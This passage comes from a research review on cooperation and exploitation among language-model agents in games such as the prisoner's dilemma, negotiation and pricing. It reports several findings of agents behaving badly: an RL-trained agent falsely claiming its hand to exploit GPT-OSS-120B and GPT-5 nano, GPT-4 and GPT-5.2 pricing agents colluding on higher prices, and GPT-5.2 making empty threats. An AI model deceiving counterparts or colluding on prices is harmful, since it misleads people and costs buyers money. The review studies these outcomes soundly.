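Contracts raised the players' combined score but could divide it unequally. Both versions of Gemini earned more than 100% of the gain from full cooperation because contract payments moved points to them from other players. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than if everyone had free-ridden, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. Claude's average is very uncertain, but it shows that an agent can sign a contract that helps the group and leaves its own principal worse off.

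The experiment also enforced the mediators' promises and the contract payments automatically. A business would need a platform or a legal system to enforce them, whereas repeated play requires only a partner that remembers earlier rounds.

### What selection did to the population

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six entries and ran 1,000 steps of a variant of replicator dynamics. Each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1f), then rescales the shares to add up to one. The table shows the average payoff on the same scale as before.

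| Arrangement | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In single-round games, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. In repeated games, selection favoured models that could reach full cooperation with each other. The average payoff in the repeated traveler's dilemma rose from 3.08 to 5.00, which is what each player earns when both always name 5. Against the final population, Gemini with reasoning earned 5.00, Claude 3.72 and Qwen3 2.67.

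Models that scored well against the original mix of agents did not always do so after selection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 at first averaged 1.78 points, the highest of any model. After selection, it earned 1.47 points, slightly below the population's average, because the partners it had profited from had become rare.

The rise in cooperation is a more reliable result than which models win. If the formula uses payoffs in the games' own units, a steady advantage of 0.05 points multiplies a model's share relative to its rival's by e⁵, or about 148, over 1,000 steps. Each pairing was repeated only three times, so a 0.05-point difference could be due to chance.

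The simulation could not include reputation, because the reputation setup has no fixed pairings from which to calculate payoffs. It also did not include an agent built to exploit cooperators, which could do well once the population cooperates almost all the time.

### A tournament against 240 classic strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, by Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani of Microsoft, tests language models against a much wider range of opponents. The models played 240 classic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Matches either lasted a known 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times.

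Singh and colleagues report that the models had an average advantage of 12.6 "wins per round". They don't explain this unit, name the models or list the strategies' scores, so it is unclear which strategies the models outscored in total points. Wins are also a poor measure of total points, since always-defect can win every match and still score the fewest points overall.

The researchers also changed the opponent's strategy mid-match. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Returning to cooperation is a mistake if the opponent keeps defecting. When the opponent switched to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the models' cooperation rate fluctuated by about 5% before settling.

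The comparison with ten human participants is unreliable. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt to a switch and people took 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. The reported payoffs are also inconsistent with the game's rules. A player that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points a round, but the model's average in the table is 4.25.

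### Strategies written in advance

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the payoffs needed to work out when aggression spreads. The table shows the average points per round for the strategies that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote when given the direct prompt.

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
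| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 |

Aggressive strategies did slightly better than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents, but much worse against cooperative opponents. Neutral strategies played almost like cooperative ones. So which type earns more depends on how many aggressive agents are in the population.

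We can use the published averages to calculate average payoffs in the populations of twelve that Willis and colleagues simulated. With four agents of each type, GPT-4o's aggressive agents earn about 2.08 points a round and its cooperative agents 2.47. With eight aggressive agents, both types earn 1.94, so selection should favour neither. Aggression should then take over in about 67% of runs, which is its share at the start, and it took over in 66%.

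Claude's aggressive strategies were weaker. With eight aggressive agents, the aggressive agents earned 1.51 points and the cooperative ones 1.84, and aggressive strategies took over in 36% of runs.

Willis and colleagues also tested noise by giving every move a 10% chance of flipping. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often aggression took over with the direct prompt.

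| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | With noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

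Noise brought most of these figures closer to what chance alone would produce. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression, because a defection might be an accident. Their payoff data show that noise also reduces what cooperators earn from each other. When two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other, they averaged 2.99 points each without noise and 2.07 with it. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in a long match with this much noise, so Claude's cooperative strategies handled accidents worse than tit-for-tat would.

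Zúñiga Bolívar finds tentative signs that Claude has become more robust to noise. Averaged over three prompts, noise cut the rate of cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in populations that started with equal numbers. But when aggressive agents started in the majority, noise cut the rate by about 15 points for the newer model and 4 for the older one. The newer model's cooperative strategies had done better there without noise, so their rate could fall further.

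He also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. Its larger populations or different way of copying strategies might explain why its results differ from his.

### Advice passed from one generation to the next

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let successful agents pass on advice. They used a donor game, in which one player decides how much to give another and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents running the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. No agent met the same partner in both roles, so giving could benefit an agent only through its reputation.

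Each donor saw what share of resources the recipient had last given away, and similar information about up to two earlier donors. Agents were told that their goal was to maximise their final number of units and that the best-performing half would survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

On average over five runs, resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need a minimum level of generosity at the start, but five runs are too few to establish that such a minimum exists.

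Groups became richer when everyone gave more, but the most generous members did not necessarily earn the most. Surviving agents had been more generous than those that did not survive in six generations of Claude's best run, but in only two generations of GPT-4o's. Generosity therefore sometimes helped a Claude agent survive, but the advantage was small.

Agents could punish a recipient by spending units to take away twice as many. With this option, Claude's average resources rose, while Gemini's fell substantially. Claude punished in 0.06% of encounters and Gemini in 14.29%.

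Selection may not explain all of Claude's improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so cooperation could have grown because agents tended to make strategies more generous when they rewrote them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different experiment with a neutral condition, in which strategies change without selection for high earnings.

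### Which features decided the outcome

The results differ less than they first appear to once the conditions are set side by side.

| Population | Did cooperative agents earn more? | Main deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models, single round | No | No later rounds |
| Recent models, fixed partners | Yes, most clearly after selection | Partners could respond |
| Recent models, changing partners | Not consistently | Good records brought little reward |
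| GPT-4o's written strategies, one third aggressive | Yes | Enough cooperative partners |
| GPT-4o's written strategies, two thirds aggressive | About the same | Share of aggressive agents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written strategies, with noise | Yes, but by less | Accidental defections |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, donor game | In some generations | Generosity at the start |
| GPT-4o, donor game | Rarely | Low generosity at the start |
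| Unnamed models, 240 classic strategies | Unknown | No scores by strategy |

Match length and the share of defectors work together. In the earlier example of tit-for-tat against always-defect, matches of n rounds give tit-for-tat the higher payoff only when its share of the population is above

1 / (2n − 3).

Tit-for-tat players need to make up about 6% of the population to outscore defectors in ten-round matches, 14% in five-round matches and 33% in three-round matches. With two rounds or fewer, they can't outscore defectors at any share. This helps explain why defectors took over Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75% chance of stopping after each round, where matches averaged 1.33 rounds.

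Fixed partners matter because the formula assumes that a defector's victim can respond. If partners change every round, later partners have to respond to an agent's record instead, but the recent models in CoopEval rarely rewarded a good record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in some runs of the donor game, but every agent in that game ran the same model, and new agents had read the survivors' advice.

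An agent that buys from the same few suppliers every month is therefore much better placed to profit from cooperation than one that deals with a stranger each time. The second agent can cooperate more safely under an enforceable contract than by relying on reputation, provided it checks what it will have to pay.

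## Can a model be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

Fine-tuning can easily make a model more cooperative. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking reasoning, it cooperated with copies of itself in nearly every round, but they did not test whether a defector could take advantage of it. An agent that serves its principal has to meet three conditions at once:

- With partners that cooperate, it earns about as much as mutual cooperation pays.
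- Against partners that defect, it earns little less than it would by defecting throughout.
- After an accidental defection by either side, it gets back to cooperation.

Tit-for-tat meets the first two requirements, but a single accidental defection traps two copies of it in a cycle of retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat can break the cycle, and over ten rounds against always-defect it earns on average only 0.9 points less than tit-for-tat. A short program can therefore come close to the target. Training a language model to do so is harder, particularly in games where the players negotiate in ordinary language.

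### Why separate learners end in mutual defection

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and training raises the probability of moves that led to above-average rewards. A move's advantage is the difference between its result and the average. When two models learn this way, each from its own rewards, every update treats the other model's current behaviour as a fixed part of the environment.

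Suppose that early in training each model cooperates in half the rounds, regardless of what the other has done. With the classic payoffs, defecting then earns 1.5 points a round more than cooperating, so the updates make both models defect more. Defecting still earns more in each round however rarely the partner cooperates, so both models end up defecting.

Cooperating would earn a model more points overall if its partner already responded to it strongly enough. A partner's cooperation is worth 3.5 points on average to a player that cooperates half the time. If the next round counts for 90% as much as this one, cooperating now would have to raise the partner's chance of cooperating next round by about 48 percentage points to make up for the 1.5 points lost. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives neither model much incentive to respond that way. A model that rewards a cooperative partner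 loses points now and benefits only after the partner has learned from it, and the training doesn't credit the model for its effect on the partner's learning.

Researchers had seen this outcome in small neural networks since the 1990s. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, which start out fairly cooperative, would escape it. They trained small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in three ten-round games:

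- The prisoner's dilemma had the classic payoffs, with the options labelled A and B and the game's name removed.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players know the values. Each player says how much it wants, and the program divides any item they both claim in proportion to their claims.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before making its claim, and both see the hands and claims afterwards.

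In the two splitting games, a pair earns most when each item goes to the player who values it more. In Trust-and-Split, each player then averages 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 when both players claim everything.

Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the models sent each other truthful messages about which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

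### How the training signal takes account of the partner

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had helped develop for small networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how its partners learn. Agents trained with an earlier opponent-shaping method, LOLA (2018), learned tit-for-tat, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for models with billions of them.

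Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner is more likely to choose moves that earn it more. The agent can therefore influence the partner by changing what the partner's moves lead to. Training works as follows:

1. The model plays complete matches against itself or, about half the time, against a stored earlier version of itself.
2. For each round, the program calculates both players' advantages. It adds up a player's rewards from that round onwards, counting later rounds less, and subtracts the average for other matches with the same random events.
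3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, giving recent ones more weight.
4. It multiplies that sum by the partner's advantage in the current round and adds the result to the agent's own advantage.
5. It makes moves with positive totals more likely and moves with negative totals less likely.

If A is the agent's advantage and B is the partner's, the credit for a move in round t is

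Aₜ + βγBₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ, summed over the earlier rounds k.

Here γ is the time discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The effect depends on how the partner has treated the agent. Suppose the partner defected in the previous round, leaving the agent with an advantage of −2, and the agent now defects, giving the partner an advantage of −2. With the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × 0.9 × (−2) = +1.62, so training encourages the retaliation. If the partner had cooperated and the agent's earlier advantage had been +2, the added term for the same defection would be −1.62, which discourages it.

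The program needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent works only from what an ordinary player would see. A firm training an agent this way for real negotiations would still have to estimate what its counterparts value.

### What the trained agents earned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with this method. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies of the trained agent averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points a round when playing each other. Copies trained without the added term averaged 1.

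The next table gives each agent's average points per round in the two splitting games. The figure of 128 is the maximum implied by the report that 109.8 points is about 86% of it.

| Game and agent | With a copy of the trained agent | With a greedy agent | With an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm, trained agent | 109.8 | 82.0 | 134.0 |
| Split No-Comm, greedy agent | 86.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 |
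| Split No-Comm, cooperator | 102.7 | 68.3 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split, trained agent | 41.6 | 26.2 | 44.9 |
| Trust-and-Split, greedy agent | 30.0 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Trust-and-Split, cooperator | 37.1 | 17.5 | 49.9 |

The trained agent meets the second condition most clearly. Against a greedy opponent, it earned 0.5 points less than a greedy agent would have in the first game and 1.3 less in the second. The unconditional cooperator lost 14.2 points in the first game and 10 in the second.

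When trained agents play each other, they earn well above the greedy payoff but less than the maximum. Two of the eight training runs in each splitting game failed and produced greedy agents. If those runs earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 points in one game and 46 in the other, close to the maximums of 128 and 50. Some of the exploitation of unconditional cooperators also comes from the failed runs.

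Each trained agent played only with copies from its own training run. Agents that two firms trained separately might cooperate less well, especially in a game that depends on how each agent interprets the other's messages.

The evidence on how the trained agent handles accidental defections comes from a few example matches. In one prisoner's dilemma match, the agent defected once after its partner defected, then cooperated again when the partner did. The partner kept cooperating while the agent punished it, but a copy of the agent might have retaliated. Piche and colleagues did not flip moves at random to simulate mistakes, so it is unknown whether two trained agents would recover from one.

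A Qwen agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The Qwen agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano in the only run, which took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in fees. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might have been harder to fool at a higher setting.

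A new agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, so this method can lead to cooperation when the partner already reciprocates. Two agents that both learn this way fail to cooperate because neither learns to reciprocate.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the Trust-and-Split settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed answers. They also trained a separate agent for each game and did not report whether an agent trained on one game could play another.

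### Rewards for following a moral rule

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed what the agent is rewarded for. They trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which it saw only the previous round. It played against tit-for-tat or against another model that was also learning. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the agent receives | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
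|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Rule | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Almost never to break the rule, and mostly to cooperate |
| Joint total | Both players' points | To cooperate |
| Selfish plus rule | Its own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To keep the rule, while cooperating about half the time |

The selfish agent learned a poor strategy for a long match. Against tit-for-tat, steady defection soon earns 1 point a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. The agent probably learned this strategy because the reward for each move covered only the current round, so later retaliation did not count against the move that provoked it.

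Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other games, with new option labels and a partner that moved at random. The rule-trained agent kept its rule in all four and mostly defected after its partner defected. The agent trained on the joint total cooperated almost every time, even in a game where mutual defection gives the highest joint total, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise that total. The agents' behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, so what they learned was partly tied to those labels.

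The joint-total agent would be easy to exploit. The researchers measured how far each agent fell short of its moral goals, not what it earned, but the game's payoffs illustrate the risk. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing and the opponent earns 40 points. A tit-for-tat agent earns 9 points and the opponent 13. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints made models cooperate more but also made them easier for self-interested opponents to exploit.

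The rule-trained agent is safer, though its reward did not teach it to retaliate, because after a partner defects it receives zero whether it cooperates or defects. Adding the agent's own points to the reward gives it a reason to retaliate. Defecting always gains one point in the current round, so it is worthwhile after the partner defects but not after the partner cooperates, when it brings a penalty of 3. The best policy under this combined reward is therefore tit-for-tat. In the later tests, however, the agent trained on the combined reward broke the rule more often than the agent trained on the rule alone.

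### Other training methods

A developer can also train an agent without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to copy those choices. The calculation assumes fixed beliefs about how other people play, so an agent trained this way might not learn to recognise an unusually hostile partner.

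*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one agent to steer what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues note that such an agent can also make its partner exploitable.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, report that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to cooperation if the agents train against a wide variety of partners. An agent that may meet many kinds of partner has to work out during the match which kind it is facing, so it adapts within the match as well as between training updates. Piche and colleagues' agents became greedy when trained without the added term against their own earlier versions. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to provide the variety that Weis and colleagues rely on.

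*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents, though not for language models. Its formula adds one term for each partner, but every term uses the same sum of the agent's own past results. After a run of bad results, training therefore encourages moves that hurt all the partners, including those that did nothing wrong.

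Standard training may reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 versions of models from seven families, at successive stages of their training, and reports that models cooperate less with longer memory and that post-training makes this drop larger.

### Would anyone deploy such an agent?

Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting or fine-tuning models to cooperate must "rely on ethically aligned users or model providers". They prefer arrangements such as contracts and mediators, which can work even when every agent is selfish.

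The payoffs support the objection for agents trained to maximize the joint total, such as the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split. A developer that replaced one of these cooperators with a greedy agent would gain 0.7 points a round when the partner was a cooperator and 10 when the partner was greedy. The switch would also cut a cooperating partner's earnings from 49.9 to 17.5.

The objection is weaker for an agent that reciprocates, because being hard to exploit also benefits its principal. Suppose every partner is either greedy or a copy of the Advantage Alignment agent. The trained agent then earns more than a greedy one would if copies make up more than about 2% of partners in Split No-Comm, or 10% in Trust-and-Split. These thresholds assume that separately trained agents would cooperate as well as copies do.

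A greedy agent earns more than the trained agent when their partners never retaliate. If the partners are a mix of unconditional cooperators and copies of the trained agent, the trained agent earns more only when the copies make up more than about 25% of the partners in Split No-Comm, or 33% in Trust-and-Split. In a market full of agents as easy to fool as GPT-OSS-120B was, a developer could earn more by training a greedy agent.

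## How well would such an agent serve the person it acts for?

An agent serves its principal well if the principal's total payoff over the whole relationship is high, even if the counterpart earns more. That total should account for trades lost because the counterpart left.

Doing well by this standard takes two abilities that can conflict: restoring cooperation after a mistake and resisting a counterpart that keeps defecting.

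### Repairing a relationship and resisting a defector

The response profiles from Payne and Alloui-Cros's 2025 three-company tournament let us quantify both abilities. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and CD again means that the player cooperated and its opponent defected.

Suppose two copies of a model have been cooperating and one of them defects once. The copy that defected is now in state DC and the other is in state CD. They choose at the same time, so the chance that both cooperate in the next round is

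P(C after CD) × P(C after DC).

For Claude 3 Haiku, this is 0.626 × 0.647, or about 40%.

Now suppose the opponent defects in every round. The player is then always in state CD or DD, depending on its own last move. If q is the share of rounds in which it cooperates in the long run, then

q = q × P(C after CD) + (1 − q) × P(C after DD),

which rearranges to

q = P(C after DD) / (1 − P(C after CD) + P(C after DD)).

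The player earns 0 points when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so if it cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, it averages 1 − q points a round. For Claude 3 Haiku, q is 0.397 / (1 − 0.626 + 0.397) = 0.515, so it averages 0.49 points a round out of a possible 1.

| Model | Both copies cooperate in the round after a stray defection | Points a round against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 0.49 |
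| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4% | 0.86 |

The model that is best at restoring cooperation is also the worst at resisting exploitation. But a principal chooses only its own agent, so it is more useful to compare agents against the same counterpart. Suppose a counterpart that has been cooperating suddenly defects. It may be a tit-for-tat player that made a mistake, or it may intend to defect from now on. We can calculate the agent's expected total over the next ten rounds in each case by applying the four probabilities round by round. For comparison, the last row shows the results of making one forgiving offer and then giving up.

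| Agent's behaviour | Tit-for-tat player that slipped | Permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku's profile | 28.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini's profile | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's profile | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| One more offer, then give up | 30 | 9 |

Of the three models' profiles, Gemini's earns the most if the chance of a slip is below about 17%, GPT-4o mini's if it is between about 17% and 44%, and Claude's if it is higher. The simple rule beats all three in both columns, so an agent can both repair relationships and resist exploitation. The models' profiles do one at the expense of the other because they respond to an opponent's tenth defection the same way they respond to its first.

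The real models may not have been so rigid, since the published probabilities pool their responses across every kind of opponent and every stage of a match. Using GPT-4o mini's profile from the 24-agent tournament with the same termination chance lowers the chance of immediate repair from 15% to 5% and raises the score against a permanent defector from 0.76 to 0.90 points a round. All three models are old, so the figures illustrate the choice a principal faces but are little help in deciding which product to buy today.

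### What changes outside the laboratory

Most business relationships have no announced last round. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, reproduce this with an 80% chance of another round, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Their values for T, R, P and S are 37, 30, 17 and 0. With a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points from cooperating and 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 from defecting throughout. If the partner always defects, an agent that opens with cooperation and then gives up earns 68 points, 17 fewer than it would by defecting from the start. A cooperative opening therefore risks 17 points to gain 45, and it pays if the chance of a cooperative partner is above

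17 / (17 + 45) = 27%.

Real counterparts also misread each other. A late delivery may look like bad faith, and a discount may go unnoticed. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that Anwar and Georgalos use for comparison, each move had a 10% chance of registering as the other. With these errors, the 27% threshold rises to 40%. Cooperation can still benefit the agent, but it needs more reason to trust its partner.

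Many counterparts can leave, but Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches kept each pair together until the end. Suppose a counterpart leaves for good as soon as the agent exploits it. With the classic payoffs, the agent earns 5 points in that round. If it then spends one round without a partner and earns nothing, exploiting one partner after another averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If new partners are available at once and know nothing of the agent's past, the same behaviour earns 5 points a round. Being able to leave also helps a forgiving agent, which can abandon a persistent defector instead of earning at most 1 point a round.

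A counterpart that knows which model it faces can work out how to exploit it. On the profiles above, a counterpart earns 3.06 points a round by always defecting against Claude 3 Haiku and 2.94 by always cooperating, so a selfish one would do slightly better by defecting throughout. Always defecting earns less than always cooperating against GPT-4o mini (1.94 versus 2.96) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.57 versus 2.86). Too much forgiveness can therefore hurt a principal more than the occasional unreturned favour, because it can make defection the counterpart's best policy.

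People may not make full use of such knowledge. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that their opponent was a computer program playing grim trigger. Only 1% to 3% of participants played exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. A company that can run thousands of trial negotiations against a public model may find its weaknesses more reliably.

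When both sides use the same model, its habits affect the principal through both its own agent and the other side's. Two copies of Claude 3 Haiku, playing by their profile, would average about 28 points each over the ten rounds after a stray defection, while two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash would average about 15. A firm that uses the same unforgiving model as all its trading partners would therefore lose a lot from each misunderstanding, even though that model protects it well against hostile strangers.

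### How people treat a machine

An agent's counterpart will often be a person, and people tend to treat machines less generously than they treat each other. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with another person or an AI agent. They trusted the AI agent to cooperate, but cooperated less with it than with another person.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested whether this also happens when the agent acts for someone. Participants in a laboratory played single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas against other people or against an artificial agent that represented a person. The agents were not language models. Participants cooperated as much with the agents as with people in the single games, but less with the agents in the repeated games, which had a known length.

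The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, which distinguishes players who defected to protect themselves from those who expected cooperation and took advantage of it. Participants exploited artificial agents more often than they exploited people, even though the loss fell on the person behind the agent. A reputation for cooperation may therefore attract exploitation, at least when the counterpart is a person and the agent cannot talk.

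*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (PsyPost, 2026) describes a related study in PNAS Nexus on how people respond when a language model acts on another person's behalf.

Anwar and Georgalos's experiment suggests that conversation can change this. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants each played seven matches for money. Most participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and all of these knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. One group could not chat with it, a second chatted with it once before each match, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played with another person and chatted with them before every round.

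| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the match | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of matches, and the person defected first in nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of these matches, while participants did so in 58%. GPT-5.2 therefore earned about 0.58 × 30 = 17 points on average in the opening round, no more than it would have earned from mutual defection. Opening with defection would have earned it about 28.5 points.

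Opening with cooperation was still reasonable, since 58% is well above the 27% needed. The comparison is rough, because a person who cooperates once may not keep cooperating. Anwar and Georgalos's estimates suggest that about 40% of participants without chat followed a strategy of always defecting.

After one conversation before the match, participants cooperated more often in the first round, about 92% of the time. This raised GPT-5.2's average score in that round to about 27 points, a large gain for the person it acts for from just a few sentences. Chatting before every round added almost nothing more.

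Location may explain part of the difference. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the group without chat played in Birmingham. Location probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap is large, at about 35 percentage points, and the two laboratories recruited from similar student populations and used the same software.

Anwar and Georgalos found no sign that people held back from cooperating with the AI once they could talk to it. Participants cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the gap had nearly disappeared by the last three matches. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it can't show whether participants treated the AI worse than a person when they couldn't talk.

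The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as less forgiving than people. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and often until the match ended. But they estimate that its play without chat matched tit-for-tat in about 90% of cases. A tit-for-tat player also punishes until the end if its opponent always defects, so long punishments are weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is less forgiving.

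Threats were less reliable than promises. When participants chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, a side that promised to cooperate if its partner did kept its promise 98% of the time. A side that threatened to punish a defection followed through in only half of the 108 cases in which the partner defected. The empty threats seem to have come mostly from GPT-5.2, although Anwar and Georgalos attribute them to the participants. By their own counts, participants made only about 14 threats in that condition, so nearly all of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. Letting a defection pass may have preserved cooperation in some matches, but a counterpart that meets the same agent repeatedly could learn to ignore its threats.

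### Agents that set prices

Repeated pricing is the commercial task closest to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a program, and the agents could not exchange messages.

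The demand formula makes this a social dilemma. Each firm earns 22.29 a period if both charge the one-period equilibrium price of 1.47, and 33.75 if both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would choose. The other two payoffs in the table follow from the formula when one firm stays at 1.92 and the other makes its most profitable cut, to about 1.66.

| Outcome for the firm | Profit in that period |
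|---|---|
| It undercuts a rival that charges the monopoly price (T) | 41.0 |
| Both charge the monopoly price (R) | 33.75 |
| Both charge the equilibrium price (P) | 22.29 |
| It charges the monopoly price and the rival undercuts it (S) | 20.2 |

The grim-trigger threshold is (41.0 − 33.75) / (41.0 − 22.29) = 0.39, so firms that expect to keep competing have good reason not to cut prices.

In the main experiment, which used GPT-4, the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the equilibrium, by an amount that depended on the wording of their prompts. Pairs of agents whose prompt repeated that they should not undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Pairs whose prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per firm, still 28% above the equilibrium profit. Buyers paid for these gains through higher prices.

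Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the more restrained prompt. Over the last 50 periods, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, 22% above the equilibrium profit. The result therefore extends beyond models of GPT-4's generation.

When a rival cut its price, an agent on average cut its own, and this response faded over several periods, a pattern that resembled punishment followed by forgiveness. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned finished simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose substantially, which shows that a plan in the prompt can cause restraint. Payne and Alloui-Cros's study of written reasons lacked this kind of direct test.

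Restraint is less profitable when only one firm practices it. When one firm used the restrained prompt and the other used the prompt that mentioned undercutting, both earned more than the equilibrium profit, but the restrained firm earned less than its rival. The restrained agent partly protected itself by charging less than it did against another restrained agent. To judge whether it served its principal badly, one would compare its profit with the 28.6 that the principal could expect by also switching to the undercutting prompt, rather than with the rival's profit.

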